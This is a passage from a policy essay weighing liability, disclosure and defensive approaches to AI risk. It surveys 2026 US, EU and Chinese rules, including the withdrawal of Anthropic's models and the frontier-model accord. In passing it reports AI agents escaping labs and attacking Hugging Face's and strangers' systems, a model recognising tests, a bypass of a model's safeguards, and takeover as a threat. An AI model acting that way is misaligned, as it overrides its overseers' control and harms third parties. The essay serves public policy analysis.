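This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company that installed the filter might then owe nothing for the fraud that got through, in which case it would release the \$6 million model even though the expected harm and the cost of the filter exceed what the model earns.

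*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge of the risk often favours liability for AI, because developers know more about their models than officials do. Running costs usually favour it too, because courts deal only with harm that happens, while a regulator also has to check products that would never have hurt anyone. Liability is weakest when the injurer can't pay or nobody sues.

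### Damages that nobody pays

If the company in the example has only \$100 million, that is the most it can lose. Its expected payment is \$2 million without the filter and \$0.5 million with it. The filter now saves the company \$1.5 million and still costs \$4 million, so the company leaves it out. It also releases the model that earns \$6 million, although the expected harm is \$10 million. Shavell (2005) calls such parties "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect more than they have.

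A negligence rule works slightly better here, because a company that buys the filter owes no damages. The filter is therefore worth buying once the company has \$200 million in assets, compared with about \$267 million under strict liability.

Damages also lose their effect if victims can't trace the harm to the company. If they do so in only one case out of four, the company's expected payment falls by three quarters, and the filter is again not worth buying. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the damage in the cases that are traced, but they would need to know how many were not. AI makes tracing difficult, because a criminal can run a downloaded model in private and a victim may never learn that the attacker used one.

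Finally, a developer would pay no damages for a catastrophe that left no court to award them, such as human extinction. Its staff want to survive too, but someone who gambles for the chance to get rich weighs the reward only against their own life, not everyone else's.

### Insurance and damages for near misses

A legislature could require developers to have enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell studies both requirements. If the company with \$100 million had to insure against the full \$500 million, and the insurer could check for the filter, the premium would be about \$10 million without it and \$2.5 million with it, so the company would install the filter. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would have no financial reason to install it. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on insurers being able to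 judge a model's safety, for which they have little past data. Insurers also couldn't pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address harms too large to insure by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. Suppose a release has a 0.01% chance of causing a \$1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of \$100 million. If the company can pay at most \$20 billion, its expected liability is only \$2 million. If the release also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss, such as a small outbreak that doctors contain, a court could add \$9.8 billion to the damages for the near miss. This would add the missing \$98 million to the company's expected liability without waiting for a catastrophe.

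This works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of one were 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would have to be \$98 billion, which the company couldn't pay. In the United States the awards might also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. A company that expects to pay billions for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it.

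### When liability deters useful products

Higher damages can drive useful products off the market. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured this effect in American medical implants. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients sued over faulty jaw and breast implants. When Vitek, which made the jaw implants, went bankrupt, its patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a material used in them. DuPont defended itself successfully, but it and other suppliers restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants then fell substantially compared with that of other medical devices.

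The comparison with other devices makes a general decline in medical research an unlikely explanation. But patents don't show how many patients lost a good implant, and some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Lawsuits reached a supplier because the manufacturer couldn't pay. An AI start-up that builds a medical tool on another company's model could also go bankrupt after an accident. If patients could then sue the model's developer, the developer might refuse to sell to medical start-ups.

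A careful company may abandon a valuable project because it fears that a court will blame it by mistake. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that safety regulation can reduce this problem. Suppose a project would earn a company \$8 million and be worth \$30 million to society, but the risk of a mistaken judgment costs the company \$10 million on average. The company would abandon the project. It would go ahead if officials could check the project's safety beforehand for \$1 million and protect the company from later lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their argument assumes that the officials' check is informative, which is doubtful for a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

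### Sacks's case for liability over approval

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss how to slow down. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House's AI "czar" until March, told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued that liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that they wanted the antitrust waiver to "form a cartel".

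Sacks accepts some before-the-fact rules. In a Bloomberg interview, he supported transparency and audit standards as long as the auditors are independent of the AI companies (summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026). He also agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should be liable for their models. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who is scathing about Sacks, also thinks liability is a key issue, because he believes large technology companies have long avoided the costs they impose on others.

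Sacks is right that a company shouldn't need a reward for making its product safe. If approval did replace liability, a company would also have less reason to fix dangers that officials had missed. But he doesn't explain how damages would deter a harm that no company could pay for, and harms of that size are the reason for the proposed slowdown. He also dismisses the antitrust waiver too quickly. Any company can slow down alone, but competitors who agree to limit what they build may break antitrust law. A narrow exemption for safety discussions would reduce that risk without allowing price fixing.

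### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI. Its *Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive that replaces one from 1985, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the company's servers. An older product counts as new if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

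A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- They must also presume a defect if the product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
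- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

A manufacturer remains responsible for harmful behaviour that an AI system learns after sale, and can't escape liability by listing every possible danger in a warning. If a hacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, which national laws can't cap.

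Companies don't have to pay if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. Their own ignorance is no excuse, so developers have a reason to keep up with safety research. But victims bear the loss from dangers that nobody could have known about, unless their country has made an exception for that type of product.

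The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or damage to property used only for work, and companies can't claim under it. Hugging Face therefore couldn't have used it after OpenAI's models attacked its systems, though other laws might have helped. A university that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity isn't liable, but a company that builds the software into its product is. The directive is well suited to cases like a faulty medical tool that injures a patient, but does much less about fraud, attacks on businesses, or free models that nobody sells.

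### How far existing law stretches

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that innovation should proceed by default because general law can adapt. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. A court can decide such a case under existing defamation law, which requires that someone published a false statement and was at fault, but has never required a human author.

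Dickinson concedes that fault can be hard to find. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause could be the code, the training data or an interaction between several systems. He thinks courts have enough options. They could leave the loss with the victim, who might have private insurance, or impose strict liability. They could also use the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which courts presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. The developer must then show that it took adequate care. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong precaution would, but only after the accident.

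His historical example is the elevator. American courts applied the ordinary duty of care to elevators, while legislatures passed some odd laws, such as a 1901 Minnesota law that required elevator operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Yet the 1905 legal treatise that Dickinson cites also lists statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors. Courts could handle elevator accidents, but this history doesn't show that they would have made elevators safe without those statutes.

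Elevator accidents also had identifiable victims and an owner to sue. General law fits Winter and Bullock's example less well. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and they think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, even though it could have done great damage. Victims might have sued later, but they would have had to show that the developer was responsible for what criminals chose to do.

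Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, also prefers existing law, and notes that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy its chatbot invented. But Chisholm would accept a rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and design a remedy to fit. A general licence for all AI products would fail this test, but a rule about models that help people make pathogens can pass it, because the danger is specific, the damage could exceed any company's assets, and officials could require tests and filters for that one ability.

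### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, whose essay appeared in April 2026, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They call this "radical optionality" and base it on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
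2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks and benefits.
3. A technology this important, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the ability to provide it.

They reject pure permissionless innovation because of the last two. Nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and AI might become as important to armies. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would have to hire experts and write rules in a hurry, and would probably do both badly. They reject strict precaution because it ignores the harm that regulation can do, and they think new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They also distrust detailed rules based on forecasts. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal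 computers soon made mostly obsolete.

Their first measure is to collect information. Companies would publish what they could safely reveal and report more sensitive findings to the government. They estimate that one American reporting rule, which the government has since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent auditors would check the companies' safety plans, and employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law.

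Governments would also test models themselves, hire more experts and help companies protect model parameters from theft. They would write rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than \$100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than \$6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency revise the definition of which models a law covers. They also oppose a federal ban on state AI laws until Congress decides what should replace them.

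They think governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on this, since even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth its cost. That is reasonable if the measures require only money, but skilled staff and legislators' attention are also scarce, so governments would still have to choose which measures come first.

### Information without power, and power that invites use

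A report changes little if the people who read it can't act. In the forest example, the option to wait was valuable because the government could still keep the forest when the biologists found something. An agency that learns a model is dangerous but has no power over its release can warn the public or ask for a new law, but Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, an essay by an engineer, tries to fill this gap. It proposes an observatory that collects data on incidents and near misses and reports directly to bodies that can quickly change a system or restrict its use. Near misses would allow them to act before anyone is hurt.

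Winter and Bullock discuss rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, which resemble capability triggers. But they leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign enemies and emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit the same powers might be useful in a real emergency.

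Critics also worry that an agency with more staff and information will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise it, and that the power to collect reports is hard to seriously abuse. The second reply is more convincing, because elected politicians may themselves want to misuse the agency. A legislature could reduce the danger by defining in advance what evidence justifies an order to stop a release, making the order expire after a few weeks, and letting the company challenge it in court.

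Radical optionality keeps the government's options open, but it may not do the same for society, because companies can still publish model parameters while officials prepare, and nobody can reverse that. Better protection against theft doesn't help if the developer chooses to give the model away. Unless the legislature adds a power to delay irreversible releases, radical optionality handles them the same way as permissionless innovation, except that officials are better informed.

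### Hardening targets and speeding up defences

A third approach is to reduce the damage from attacks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Better software repair and faster vaccine production are good candidates for this. Winter and Bullock describe d/acc as a way to avoid a future in which a few secretive, centralised projects develop the most powerful AI.

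This approach doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker or control every developer, so it also works against foreign models and open weights. Speed matters because open models match closed ones at hacking after roughly six months. Suppose hospitals install software fixes at a steady rate and take 12 months on average. If fixes are available when a closed model appears, about 61% of hospitals will still be vulnerable six months later. If hospitals took two months on average, about 5% would still be vulnerable.

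Hospitals may not pay to secure their own networks, because each bears the whole cost while others that share data with it also benefit, so there is a case for public money. It can also be hard to tell which technologies favour defence, since a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Some attacks may have no good defence. Clean indoor air can slow an unfamiliar airborne disease, but a vaccine takes time to develop and produce, and secure computers may not stop an AI system that is much better at hacking than the people who protect them.

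### Which harms each rule reaches in time

The value of each rule depends on how soon someone notices the harm and what they can still do about it:

| Harm | Liability | Disclosure and readiness to act | Stronger defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical tool recommends wrong doses | Works if patients can prove the link and the company can pay | Helps officials notice a pattern across hospitals | Pharmacists can catch some errors |
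| Fraud takes small sums from many people | Weak, because few victims sue | Works if officials can order changes | Banks can block suspicious payments |
| Criminals use an open-weights model to attack hospitals | Weak, because victims may not trace the model | Too late to recall the model, but warnings help | Works if hospitals fix flaws first |
| A model helps someone start an epidemic | Too late for victims, and a weak deterrent if damage exceeds assets | Works only if officials act before the instructions spread | Can limit the outbreak |
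| An AI system takes control from people | No court can enforce a judgment | Works only if officials can stop the system in time | May slow it, but nobody knows by how much |

To prevent an epidemic or a takeover, officials may have to act before a model's release, and sometimes during its training. They could leave release free in general but keep the power to halt a particular model when tests or a near miss reveal a specific danger. That power is useless if they first hear about the model on the day its parameters go online. Even readiness to act therefore requires developers of models that could cause such disasters to notify officials in advance and delay release briefly so that officials can read the test results.

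## Which defaults current AI laws set

As of early December 2026, American, European and Chinese law differ on when officials learn about a new AI model and whether they can stop its release, and American practice differs from American law.

The table applies the four parts of a default to each regime. It begins with ordinary AI products in the United States, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic ten days later, and an accord that six companies signed in September. It then covers state laws in California and New York, the EU's AI Act, and China's rules for AI services open to the public.

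| Regime | Trigger | Burden of proof | Standard of proof | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI products in the US | None before release | Whoever claims harm | The ordinary rules of the courts | Release |
| Executive order, as written | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Nobody | None | Release, with earlier government access if the company agrees |
| Letter to Anthropic | Officials' concern about national security | Anthropic | Unpublished | No access for foreigners, and so for anyone |
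| September accord | A company's signature | The company, with an outside auditor | The company's own | Release |
| California and New York | Training with more than $10^{26}$ operations | The developer must publish and report; the state must prove a violation | The developer's own safety framework | Release |
| EU: banned uses | A use on the list | The regulator, who needs to show only that the use is on the list | No proof of harm needed | Forbidden |
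| EU: high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring | The provider | Written requirements, which most providers check themselves | Release until the duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| EU: most capable general-purpose models | High capability, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | The developer assesses risks; the Commission must justify a restriction | Less than proof of harm | Release |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider | Published pass marks and officials' acceptance | No public launch |

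### A voluntary federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It begins with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to use classified tests to set a threshold for AI models' hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model is above the threshold. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer may also help officials choose those partners.

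The purpose is to let utilities, banks and hospitals strengthen their systems before attackers have the same tools. But the 30-day period applies to the government, and the order sets no minimum period for the partners. If hospitals take a year on average to install software fixes, only about 8% would have installed them after a month, so a short head start would protect few hospitals.

The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore block a model ten days later without breaching the order.

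### The letter that withdrew two models

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier.

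The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without proposing a rule or inviting comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

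Rozenshtein finds this authority plausible but doubts that it clearly covers people who use a model over the internet, since the parameters never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

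If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal prevented almost no harm, because attackers could use another model. But if the technique gave people a working cyber weapon, as Sacks said, losing Fable for a few weeks was a minor harm by comparison. Outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right, because the letter contained no details and the government published no evaluation.

In effect, the letter applied strong precaution to one company. Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could offer the models again, without knowing what would satisfy them. It warned that if the government treated every narrow gap in a model's safeguards this way, no frontier developer could release anything, because all safeguards have such gaps. The Cato Institute objected that the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike, so other laboratories should have received letters too.

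Stratfor reports that on 26 June the department let a small set of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers had therefore learned that the government could withdraw a model, but they still didn't know how to prevent a withdrawal.

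### Why critics call this licensing

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had made such a request before a release. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day. OpenAI said it didn't think this process "should become the long-term default".

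Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the full title of *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis in Lawfare. In August he had argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing agency does. No statute requires a company to take part, but the letter to Anthropic is an implicit threat to any company that refuses. In his view, none of these steps amounts to licensing on its own, but together they do.

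The Federation of American Scientists points out that the voluntary framework itself carries no legally enforceable penalty for companies that depart from it. But officials can still use export controls, which carry criminal penalties, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

Conner's argument calls for caution because it relies on two cases. OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody knows what consequences it would have faced for refusing. Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before launching Fable 5, so its case doesn't show that cooperation protects a company. The cases show that the government can withhold permission, but not that every frontier model now needs it.

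A published AI testing framework could have settled this. The administration reportedly finished a framework in early August, but the AI Now Institute says only the participating companies would see the details. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still wouldn't release it.

*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the framework excludes models that anyone can download. If irreversibility were the main concern, the government would start with those models. Legal limits may partly explain the exclusion. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

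Supporters of permissionless innovation were among the critics. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared the government's power to a sword of Damocles over every laboratory. They still oppose a licensing agency but asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) similarly argues that formal drug-style approval would be a mistake for AI but would at least come with technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal.

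The administration describes its own policy differently. Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order on AI as a hindrance to innovation, although Conner considers the rules in that order minor compared with the new system. In December 2025 Trump also told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Six months later his administration took a frontier model off the market, which the European Commission didn't yet have the power to do under the AI Act. The sociologist Alondra Nelson called the administration's approach "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", in a remark quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026).

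### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

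The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

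Stan notes that the auditors have no binding deadline. The companies also set their own standards, so a model could pass an audit and still be dangerous. The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. Its main value is that auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed or played down.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, as Davis Polk notes of the New York law.

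A state can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, so the capability triggers that companies set for themselves are enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. California requires developers to publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Neither law requires permission to release a model. New York came closer in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of its law that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then aligned the bill with California's law and removed the ban.

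Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York counts a loss of control as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a similar attack might not qualify under that clause. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so companies may write more frankly, but the public will learn less.

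The fines are small for a company with \$500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives a maximum of \$1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of that revenue, and \$3 million for later ones.

An Illinois law starts in 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's proposed second RAISE Act would go further by adding independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and it could limit the computing available to developers, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Such a limit would change the interim rule, which none of the current state laws does.

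### The European Union's three defaults

The EU's AI Act sets different defaults for different uses of AI. It bans a few outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A regulator doesn't have to show that a banned app has hurt anyone, because legislators have already decided that the use is unacceptable.

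High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight before they sell a system, though most can check their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The law is precautionary in design, but until the duties start, the default in practice is release. A company can sell a hiring tool without meeting the duties, subject to existing law on discrimination, data protection and product liability.

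Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, as ComplianceHub notes.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer for more safeguards and, where necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. These powers resemble weak precaution. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, the Commission has to work from a published text.

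It is disputed whether these powers cover laboratory accidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's escapes. The exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a stranger's computers is certainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that doesn't fit an escape well.

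The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that officials should read the rules on models according to their purpose, so that companies can't leave such incidents unreported. That reading would serve the Act's aims better, though a court might still hold the Commission to the wording. The question may come up soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

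### China's filing system

China in effect requires official acceptance before some generative AI services launch to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Companies wait for officials to accept the filing before they open the service to everyone, so it works as a licence in practice.

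The 2024 technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit restricts needless refusals, which precautionary rules often don't address.

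The numerical pass marks set a clearer standard of proof than the American framework does, but officials still have discretion because the list of unacceptable content starts with violations of "core socialist values", which they can interpret as they like. The pass marks are also too low for catastrophic risks. A model that gave one unacceptable answer in ten could pass, which might be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

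The measures exempt companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so like the American state laws, they do little to control what a model might do during training or internal use.

### Who decides when the standard is secret

An official who can stop a release without published criteria can also favour one company over another. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly names one political party's national committee a trusted partner and excludes the other's. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but a company harmed by such a decision would struggle to prove it, because there is no public standard to compare the decision with. Londoño (2026) wrote in October, in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits" and that this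 puts free expression at risk. An AI company that fears for its next release has a reason to keep its models from offending the officials who decide.

Courts offer companies limited protection against export control decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations with the White House.

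The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy and speed. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry officials. A formal rule might also take months when officials need to respond to a danger in days. But the case for secrecy covers only the tests, and the government can still publish the rules about who has to take them. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified and publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Congress could also allow emergency orders and still require written reasons and a quick hearing.

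Letting companies release models without approval doesn't remove discretion either. Third Way notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have limited their models with the strongest hacking abilities to selected organisations. The companies decide who gets this early access, and a hospital they leave out has no right to an explanation, just as a developer had no right to one from the Commerce Department in June.

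A company controls only its own model, and its customers can go to a competitor, while a government can stop every company in the country. But voters and legislators can at least demand that the government publish its rules. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so under a transparent and fair statute, which Congress hadn't passed as of early December.

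### A request to stop cryptography research

In early December 2026, officials tried to influence AI companies' research before there was a product to release. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that their AI research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. The NSA then asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026).

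*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. So an informal request isn't always an order, even after what happened to Fable.

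The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would repair them. The NSA's request would make more sense if the research produced attacks much faster than repairs, or if the findings were likely to leak.

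The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It may want time to fix a weakness or to exploit it, and the public can't tell which. Banks, hospitals and ordinary users depend on the same cryptography but had no part in the decision. The companies reported their findings voluntarily. If such reports lead officials to ask for a halt, the next laboratory has a reason to delay reporting.
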